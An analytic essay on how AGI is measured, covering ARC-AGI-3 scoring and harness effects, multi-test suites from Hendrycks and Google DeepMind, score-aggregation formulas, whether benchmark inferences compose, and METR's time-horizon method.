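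Suppose a system plays an environment with five levels. It matches people on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never solves the fifth.

| Level | Weight | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 7 |

The environment score is 7/15, or 46.7%. A further rule caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, but the system's score is already below that. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

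A system that solved all five levels with about 46% more actions than people would also score 46.7%, and one that solved them with three times as many actions as people would score 11%. The score therefore combines how much a system solves with how quickly it learns, and a reader can't separate the two from the total alone.

The average person would also score below 100%. About half of the people who finish a level take more actions than the baseline, and those who give up score nothing on the levels they don't finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public environments. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a low human score, but the scoring rule makes an average well below 100% likely.

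The rule doesn't count anything a system does between actions, including how long it reasons. That fits Chollet's formula, which also leaves out computing power, but the omission matters if efficiency is defined more broadly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 to test on the 55 semi-private environments at its highest reasoning setting, or about $475 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $20 per environment. It publishes costs alongside scores.

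### High scores without general ability

#### Brute force

In 2020, the first competition based on ARC-AGI-1 drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of grid operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until one fitted the examples. Much of the insight came from the people who had written these operations by hand. The program could not learn anything except grid puzzles, just as Deep Blue could only play chess. Programs of this kind dominated the competition for the next three years.

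Brute force also worked on early versions of the games. ARC Prize released six preview environments in 2025. The winner of the preview competition trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored as widely as possible to try to reach a win. Another program did no training and only kept a map of which screens led to which. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels.

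Counting actions is the main defence against programs that wander through thousands of screens, because they get almost no credit even if they eventually win. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as humans need. The designers required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were more lenient with tutorial levels. On the first level of ls20, random play wins once in 355 tries.

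#### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising extensively on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process millions of times. The private puzzles will then closely resemble puzzles the model has practised.

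ARC Prize believes that this happened to the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet it wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits. It had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training. This doesn't show how much that material raised its score, but GPT-5.2's scores dropped when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, which suggests that familiarity with the format can matter.

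Small specialised systems provide further evidence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. The two systems faced different puzzles, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, nobody would call the small model nearly as intelligent as Opus 4.5, which can also write software and discuss history.

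This problem comes from a difference between the theory and the test. Under Chollet's formula, a model that had practised on a million similar puzzles would get little credit for solving another. The ARC-AGI tests can't adjust for this practice, because companies don't disclose what their models trained on. Their scoring treats every test-taker as starting with only core knowledge, so the scores are too high for any system that starts with more.

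#### Public, semi-private and private environments

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make practice less useful by hiding most of its environments from developers. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public environments, which show what the games are like, and 110 hidden ones that are harder and rely on different mechanics. Of the hidden environments, 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models through their APIs, with a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are fully private and are used to score the competition, where entries run without internet access.

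Scores on the public environments mean little, because ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached about 99% by having Claude models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. They also replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result, whereas ARC Prize's human testers did not get a second chance.

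The hidden environments don't rule out targeted training. The launch paper warns that a developer could train on large numbers of imitation games, and outsiders usually can't tell whether one has. Systems built for the competition show that special preparation can produce high scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's competition leaderboard while running on a single graphics card. The system kept files of confirmed and rejected rules for each game, and used weights that Frieder had trained further by reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design choices, most of which a person made with these tests in mind.

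### How much depends on the harness?

At launch, ARC Prize said its official leaderboard would show what models could do without a specially designed harness. Every model would get the same short instructions and no tools. ARC Prize reasoned that a person can walk into the testing centre and play without preparation, so an AGI should be able to too.

An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 supported this policy. Researchers at Duke University, who had seen only three of the public environments, built a harness that let the model run code to search its record of past moves. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another environment, but on a different environment the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses contain strategies that suit only some games, and that models could read the grids well.

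The two results prove less than that. They are extreme cases from a larger set, and a harness that helps a model search its own history doesn't obviously give it a strategy for particular games. The jump to 97.1% could also mean that Opus 4.6 could already learn the game but couldn't keep track of what it had learned.

OpenAI found strong evidence for that explanation in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private environments, although it could win at Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. If both tests measure how well a model plays unfamiliar games, the results should have been more consistent. OpenAI's researchers examined the model's attempts and found two problems with the official harness.

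1. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes.
2. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so this leaves room for 42 grids at most, and some levels take people about 50 actions.

OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning between turns and had it summarise old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. Both settings were already standard in OpenAI's products.

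Chollet largely accepted the criticism. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguished harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from general settings available to any customer, which he said were acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue".

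ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the model provider's own system to preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. Neither harness contains advice about the games, which is consistent with the launch policy's main principle, but the leaderboard no longer keeps the promise of identical conditions for every model.

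The adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember their thinking from one move to the next. If a tester wiped a person's memory after every action, a poor result would not show that the person learns slowly. But the standard harness is better for comparing companies, and a model that takes good notes should not need much else.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. A system would get about the same score by completing only the first level, at human speed, in one environment out of 13. The table shows some later scores on the semi-private environments, taken from the launch paper, Faisal, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

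| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the standard score was much lower, so it presumably came from an adapter.)

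Progress was very fast with either harness, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many people exaggerated the latest jump by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. On the standard one, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

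With OpenAI's adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers turned its reasoning off, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness with maximum reasoning. A model with its reasoning off should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit may come from keeping a good record of the game. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said that the benchmark's environments "isolate abstract reasoning", but the harness results contradict this because the scores also depend heavily on memory.

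The choice of harness even changes which model scores highest. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by about two with the adapter. The ranking reversed although the environments stayed the same, contrary to Hardt's defence of benchmarks, which holds that rankings stay stable even when scores change.

Models with similar scores on one version of the test can also score very differently on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and 83.9% and 81.7% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Different harnesses may explain part of this gap. Inkling may also have had a lot of practice with grid puzzles and none with games, or learning by exploration may be a separate ability from finding a rule in examples. ARC Prize favors the explanation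 that the third version tests more components of intelligence than the first two. This is plausible, but it means that a high score on one version is weak evidence of skill acquisition in the theory's broader sense.

### Did the series detect the arrival of AI reasoning?

ARC Prize's strongest evidence that its tests measure something important comes from 2024. Chollet argues that a model that mostly retrieves patterns from its training data should fail at new puzzles, however large it is. This prediction could easily have been wrong, since scores on most other benchmarks rose steadily as models grew. But on ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's models rose only from 0% (GPT-3, 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, 2024). Then o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said all intuitions about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison,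 2024).

The launch paper for ARC-AGI-3 claims that ARC-AGI-1 was at the time the only benchmark to show precisely when leading models began to reason about new problems. The paper connects this change to reasoning models later becoming useful enough at programming to change how people write software. This is a success for the theory, because scores on a test that only reflected the general factor in benchmark scores would have risen along with the others between 2020 and 2024.

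The word "only" is harder to defend. Krakauer found that reasoning models also made unusually large gains on hard mathematics and science questions, so the change showed up on other benchmarks too, though less dramatically. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so the test did not show what the model could do with a completely unfamiliar format. Nor did a high score require the new kind of model. In the 2024 competition, a specialised system reached 53.5% on the private puzzles by training itself further on each puzzle's examples during the test. A jump to 75.7% could therefore have had several explanations, and it was informative because people already knew that o3 was a general model and not a puzzle-solver.

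### Why a perfect score does not establish AGI

The launch paper says that a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency, on average, across all the private environments. GPT-6.2 Astra met that standard on the semi-private set, where it scored 100% with the adapter. Some people took GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September as a sign that AGI had arrived, but Constantin reports that ARC Prize made no such claim. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, agreed with ARC Prize. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) praised the model for building explicit descriptions of how each game worked, but wrote that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was and predicted trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

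ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its environments cover only a small part of that. People who solve one take about eight minutes, and every level has a definite way to win. Learning to be a nurse takes years, without a clear signal of when each part has been mastered. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and neither met the group's standard for an employee.

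So the test works better for ruling AGI out than for establishing it. If a system can't learn in any number of moves what untrained people learn in eight minutes, it lacks an ability that AGI requires by this definition. But a low score can have other causes. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in early July looked like such a failure, but a large part of the shortfall came from a harness that kept deleting the model's reasoning.

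ARC Prize said before any model did well on ARC-AGI-3 that it was measuring the remaining gap between AI and people and would need new versions as the gap changed, so it can't fairly be accused of moving the goalposts. A drawback of this policy is that if no single version can confirm that a system is generally intelligent, only predictions that come true elsewhere, such as the one about larger models, can support the theory.

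ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas instead of the application of known ones. The first three versions were persuasive because ordinary people with no training could solve tasks that the best machines could not. The designers may find it hard to preserve that contrast, because few people have ever come up with an important new idea.

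## Why use a suite of varied tests, and what can a suite establish?

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games, and even its developer, ARC Prize, doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. After GPT-6 Astra scored close to perfect, an expert told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Someone looking for broader evidence can use a suite, a collection of many different tests, and report the results as a profile or as one combined score.

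### Why several tests can be better than one

A single test leaves out most of what general intelligence includes. Its format may suit some systems better than others, and a developer can prepare a model specifically for it. A suite covers more ground and is harder to prepare for. Its main advantage is that different tests are unlikely to err in the same way.

A suite of tests helps only if the tests have different flaws. Suppose a model lacks general ability but has a 30% chance of passing any one test through some flaw, such as memorised answers or clues in the wording. If five tests have unrelated flaws, its chance of passing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five have the same flaw, a model that can exploit it once can exploit it every time, so the chance stays at 30%.

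Existing benchmarks often fail in the same way. Among the benchmarks Desai and colleagues compared, a shared format seemed to matter more than a shared concept. Shared material causes a similar problem. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* warns that three tests built from the same sources are not three independent pieces of evidence. For example, three reading tests that use the same news articles will all overrate a model that trained on those articles.

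A suite of varied tests can also reveal that one of them is too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 but could win at a new commercial game, so OpenAI looked for the fault in the harness.

### Ten abilities and one AGI score

The suite that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. A standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built ten abilities from the rest, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 is an AGI by their definition.

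| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
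| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in two years, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. Neither model could store new memories, and both made up facts too often to earn any of the four retrieval points for accuracy. One question used to test this is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added a score for any model newer than GPT-5 to the project's website.

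The suite describes tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system on these tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the suite harder to train for and slower to go out of date than a fixed benchmark. But two people may choose different questions or mark the answers differently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could publish different scores, so a gap of a few points between two models would mean little unless the same people had tested both.

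Even what counts as one ability affects the total. The theory's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, but the AGI score counts them separately. If the score combined them, leaving nine abilities instead of ten, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues set out a different suite for Google DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They think earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. One of the team, Shane Legg, had earlier worked with Hutter to define intelligence as reward across all computable environments.

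The framework divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

1. The testers give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty. The tasks vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
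2. A large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its profile, with no overall total.

Percentiles relative to human performance are easier to interpret than percentages of correct answers. A score of 70% on a memory test could be excellent or terrible, but a system in the 70th percentile has done better than 70% of the people tested.

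Percentiles can still mislead when people combine them. A system above the median in all ten faculties beats at least half of the human sample in each faculty, but not the same half each time. Burnell and colleagues' claim that such a system matches at least half of the sample can therefore mislead. If people's scores in the ten faculties follow a normal distribution and correlate at .5, about the usual figure for mental tests, only about one person in 11 is below the median in every faculty. A system just above every median would therefore outperform only about 9% of people in all ten. About the same share of people would be above every median, so most people would fail this standard.

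The paper shows profiles only for invented systems. Burnell and colleagues found good existing tests of problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in the tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They are working with academic researchers on private tests to fill these gaps.

The two suites can also judge the same system differently. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. The suites also differ on memory. Suppose an assistant writes notes about every conversation and rereads them the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, on how well it keeps track of information, regardless of how it does so. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a workaround a "capability contortion", which can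 hide the lack of real long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tools can also invalidate a test, since a system that looks up historical dates online demonstrates search rather than memory.

### How the formula changes the score

The formula used to combine scores can greatly change the result. Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0.

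Neither number describes the system well, because 81 doesn't show that it can't remember anything new and 0 doesn't reflect what it can do. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If the missing ability's score rose from 0 to 1, the arithmetic mean would rise by 0.1, while the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 57.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that averages over a whole family of means,

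M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities. If p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. To keep the formula from breaking down at zero, Fourati replaces each 0 with a tiny positive number.

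The table applies this method to the two GPT models and to two invented systems. (Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, not 57%.)

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |
| Nine abilities at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 23 | about 34 |
| All ten abilities at 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 instead of 0 only because a tiny number replaces its zero for memory storage. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the mean to 8. The coherence score depends much less on the choice of replacement number, but it is still very sensitive to the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 61, three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score would more than double to about 55. Testers who use a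 strict formula therefore need to measure a system's weakest ability especially accurately.

Fourati supports the coherence score by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results (about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model) than 58% is. This is weak evidence because the percentages have no common unit. Choosing easier puzzles could double the ARC-AGI-2 scores without any change in GPT-5's abilities.

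The same problem affects Fourati's analysis of 17 existing benchmarks. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder competition problems. A strict mean treats the 1% as a nearly complete lack of an essential ability, although the 94% shows that the model was good at mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro got a coherence score of 67% on this suite, but none of the 17 benchmarks tests memory from one day to the next, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Fourati accepts that no formula can detect a weakness in an ability that the suite doesn't test.

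### Should strengths make up for gaps?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain new information. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile of scores along with the total.

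Still, a gap doesn't always rule out general intelligence. If a deaf person scored 0 on the auditory tasks, a geometric mean would make their total 0 too, but that wouldn't mean they lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues similarly note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

The answer depends on which abilities are essential, and no formula can determine that. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. A system with perfect reasoning and language but no ability to sense or move would score 50% on that measure. Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement out of theirs. Both measures draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, so the theory doesn't settle which abilities are essential either.

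Evidence could help show which abilities are essential. If memory storage is, systems without it should fail at many other things people can do, such as learning a job over several weeks. Systems that can't keep a beat should manage nearly everything else if that ability is not essential. Burnell and colleagues expect a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to prevent a system from doing some real tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still need to show this. Until researchers do, a profile of scores is safer than a total because readers can apply their own minimum standard to each score.

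### Three questions about a combined score

Reynolds's later paper, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (July 2026), separates three questions that people often mix together when arguing about totals.

Scores are commensurable if they share a scale on which it makes sense to add them. Five more points in law may represent much more or much less improvement than five more points in mathematics, even if both scales run from 0 to 100. Equal weights also don't give tests equal influence on the ranking. If every model scores between 88 and 92 on knowledge but anywhere from 10 to 90 on vision, vision will almost entirely determine the ranking.

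Whether a strength may offset a weakness (compensability) depends on how people will use the score. In a general description of a system, good mathematics might reasonably make up for mediocre writing. But for a law firm, perfect arithmetic would not make up for citing a nonexistent court case in a legal memo.

An average can also hide changes within a single benchmark. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports an experiment in which Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared scores before and after. In the typical comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so a reader who saw only the averages would have thought the models were stable.

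A result is projectible if it supports a particular conclusion about untested cases. A total score could pass the first two checks and still not be projectible, and for claims about AGI, projectibility is the hardest check to pass.

### From tested to untested tasks

Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds shows that the same observations can support conflicting predictions. Suppose a model passes a suite of tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning, and every task takes less than an hour. The model may be generally capable, or it may be good only at tasks that short. Both explanations fit all the results, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would do on a project that takes a week.

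If a model might be succeeding only because its tasks are short, adding equally short tests in medicine and history would not help to settle the question. A single week-long project in law would help more than short tasks in ten new subjects. The model might also depend on familiar formats or do well only when a task requires no tools. A suite should therefore vary whatever critics suspect is responsible for the success, and the number of subjects it covers is a poor measure of how well it does this.

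Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't directly address this problem. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it requires a system to cover ten areas but not to carry its abilities over to new conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues do advise graders to rephrase questions and try similar ones, which protects against memorised answers but doesn't show whether performance differs between short and long tasks.

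People's test scores raise the same logical problem, since nobody tests a person on everything either. But psychologists have a century of evidence about what else people with a given score can usually do. There is much less evidence of this kind for AI systems, and new models may make it out of date.

### Why two sound studies may not add up

A claim about AGI often depends on several studies by different people. One group reports a system's results on a suite, another tests a product built from that system, and a third studies how well people catch its mistakes. Reynolds argues that even if each conclusion is sound, the conclusions may not connect into a single argument.

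Sometimes separate studies leave part of a task untested, even when their results seem to cover it. In an example from the paper, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from an application that searches for cases itself. These results don't show that memos checked by lawyers are nearly always right, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the application misses a decisive case in 20% of requests, both results can be correct while a fifth of the final memos are seriously wrong.

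Companies advertised that their legal research tools didn't "hallucinate", or invent information, because the tools drew on trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested tools from two large providers, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Links can also fail when the two studies examine the same systems and errors. Suppose a weak system makes 40 errors in a set of memos and reviewers catch 39 of them, because most are obvious. A strong system makes only 10 errors, but they are subtle and reviewers catch 6. Overall, reviewers catch 45 of 50 errors, or 90%. Applying that average to both systems would suggest that four errors remain in the weak system's memos and one in the strong system's, but in fact one remains in the weak system's and four in the strong system's. The system with the better test results produces the worse final memos, even though the error counts and the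 90% are accurate.

### How evidence can accumulate

Evidence about general ability can still build up. Reynolds's principle rules out combining studies automatically, but researchers can check whether a particular combination is valid. In the last example, the prediction would be right if they reported separately how often reviewers catch each system's errors.

A longer chain of studies might start by testing many independently developed systems on a suite and checking whether their score profiles predict errors on a sample of real tasks. A second study could measure how many errors remain on the same tasks after people review the work. A third could repeat this at other workplaces and with later models. If each study began where the previous one ended and carried forward its uncertainty, the suite would support a claim about work it never tested directly. Reynolds writes that such a conclusion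 is "as broad as the composed path and no broader".

Studies can also support the same claim without depending on one another. If a suite, a panel of experts and an experiment on a model's internals all suggest that the model can reason, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of them, provided they don't share flaws. Direct evidence can sometimes replace the suite. A law firm that tests an application on several hundred of its own memos can decide whether to use it for that kind of memo without knowing whether the underlying model is generally intelligent.

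This reply answers the worry that a suite can establish nothing beyond its own questions. It doesn't establish that a system can do anything a person can, because no chain of studies will cover every task. Claims that a system meets a stated minimum in ten specified abilities, or that it can do most of the jobs on a particular list, are much easier to support.

### One model, several verdicts

The announcements about GPT-6 Astra show what happens when people skip these steps. At the launch on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, while OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived,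 and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In the earlier one, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026), a different kind of evidence. His company also sells the chips that Astra trained on.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but now cited ten very different tasks he had chosen with Miles Brundage, of which a system would have to complete at least eight. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of these tasks seem to require superintelligence, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. If they do require it, a system could fail them and still match an ordinary educated adult. Forrester uses its own four-stage scheme and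 concludes that Astra is an AGI.

AGI Society was more systematic and compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, starting with Turing's. The table shows how the verdict changes with the framework.

| Framework | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Does it support calling Astra an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's test of conversation | Results from earlier GPT models | Only indirectly |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, 62.7% on the standard harness | No, because ARC Prize says a top score is not proof |
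| OpenAI's 2018 definition, based on paid work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not shown, since neither score compares Astra with people across most paid work |
| Forrester's four stages | Forrester's own assessment | Yes, but "just barely competent" |

These verdicts are compatible because they concern different questions. AGI Society also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. Of these, long-term memory storage would be especially useful to test, since it accounted for ten of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked.

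Astra's published results also do not amount to a single suite, because they came from different setups. Its top ARC-AGI-3 score required an adapter, and its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam required tools. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof and Astra only formalised and checked it. Adding the proof to Astra's best scores therefore describes a combination of systems that no one has run on all the tests.

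## Do benchmark scores predict performance outside the test?

AI researchers can check a benchmark the way an employer checks a block test, by seeing whether the scores predict something that matters outside the test. This check depends less on a definition of intelligence than any other check on a benchmark. People who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI can still agree on whether models with higher scores complete more of a company's work.

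### How a predictive study works

1. Researchers test a group of models and record the scores before anyone knows how the models will do elsewhere.
2. Other people, who don't know the scores, measure an outcome outside the test, such as the share of tax returns each model completes without a mistake.
3. The researchers use some of the models to work out how the scores relate to the outcome.
4. They predict the outcome for the remaining models, preferably later ones from other developers, and compare the predictions with the results.

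The study also needs a simple baseline to compare with the benchmark. Newer models are better at most things, so a model's release date alone would predict many outcomes. Researchers should judge a benchmark by how much its scores improve on predictions based on release date.

Few AI benchmarks have a study comparing their scores with outcomes outside the test. Companies replace their models within months, often before anyone can measure outcomes that take longer to appear, and they keep most data on how people use the models private. There are also few models to compare. If scores and outcomes correlate at .6 across ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.05 to .89, so the data are consistent with either no correlation or a very strong one.

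Some studies partly test whether benchmark scores predict performance outside the test. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on office tasks such as searching files and querying databases. Newer models usually beat older ones from the same family on standard benchmarks, but not always on these tasks. However, the tasks were themselves a benchmark, built by Roig's own company. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) properly tests a forecast by fitting a trend to earlier models and checking it against later ones, but it forecasts only scores on the same benchmark.

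### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has made the best-known attempt to express benchmark scores in units that mean something outside the test. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, not how long the model takes.

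*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR calculated the time horizons it published up to May 2026.

1. METR wrote 228 software tasks, such as training a program to sort data into categories, each with an automatic check of the result.
2. Software engineers attempted the tasks against the clock, usually about four times per task. METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it lacked usable times and relied on an expert's value.
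3. Each model attempted the tasks, usually several times.
4. For each model, METR fitted the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When p is 50%, the left side is 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same model would have a 13% chance of completing a four-hour task, and its horizon for 80% success would be about 24 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

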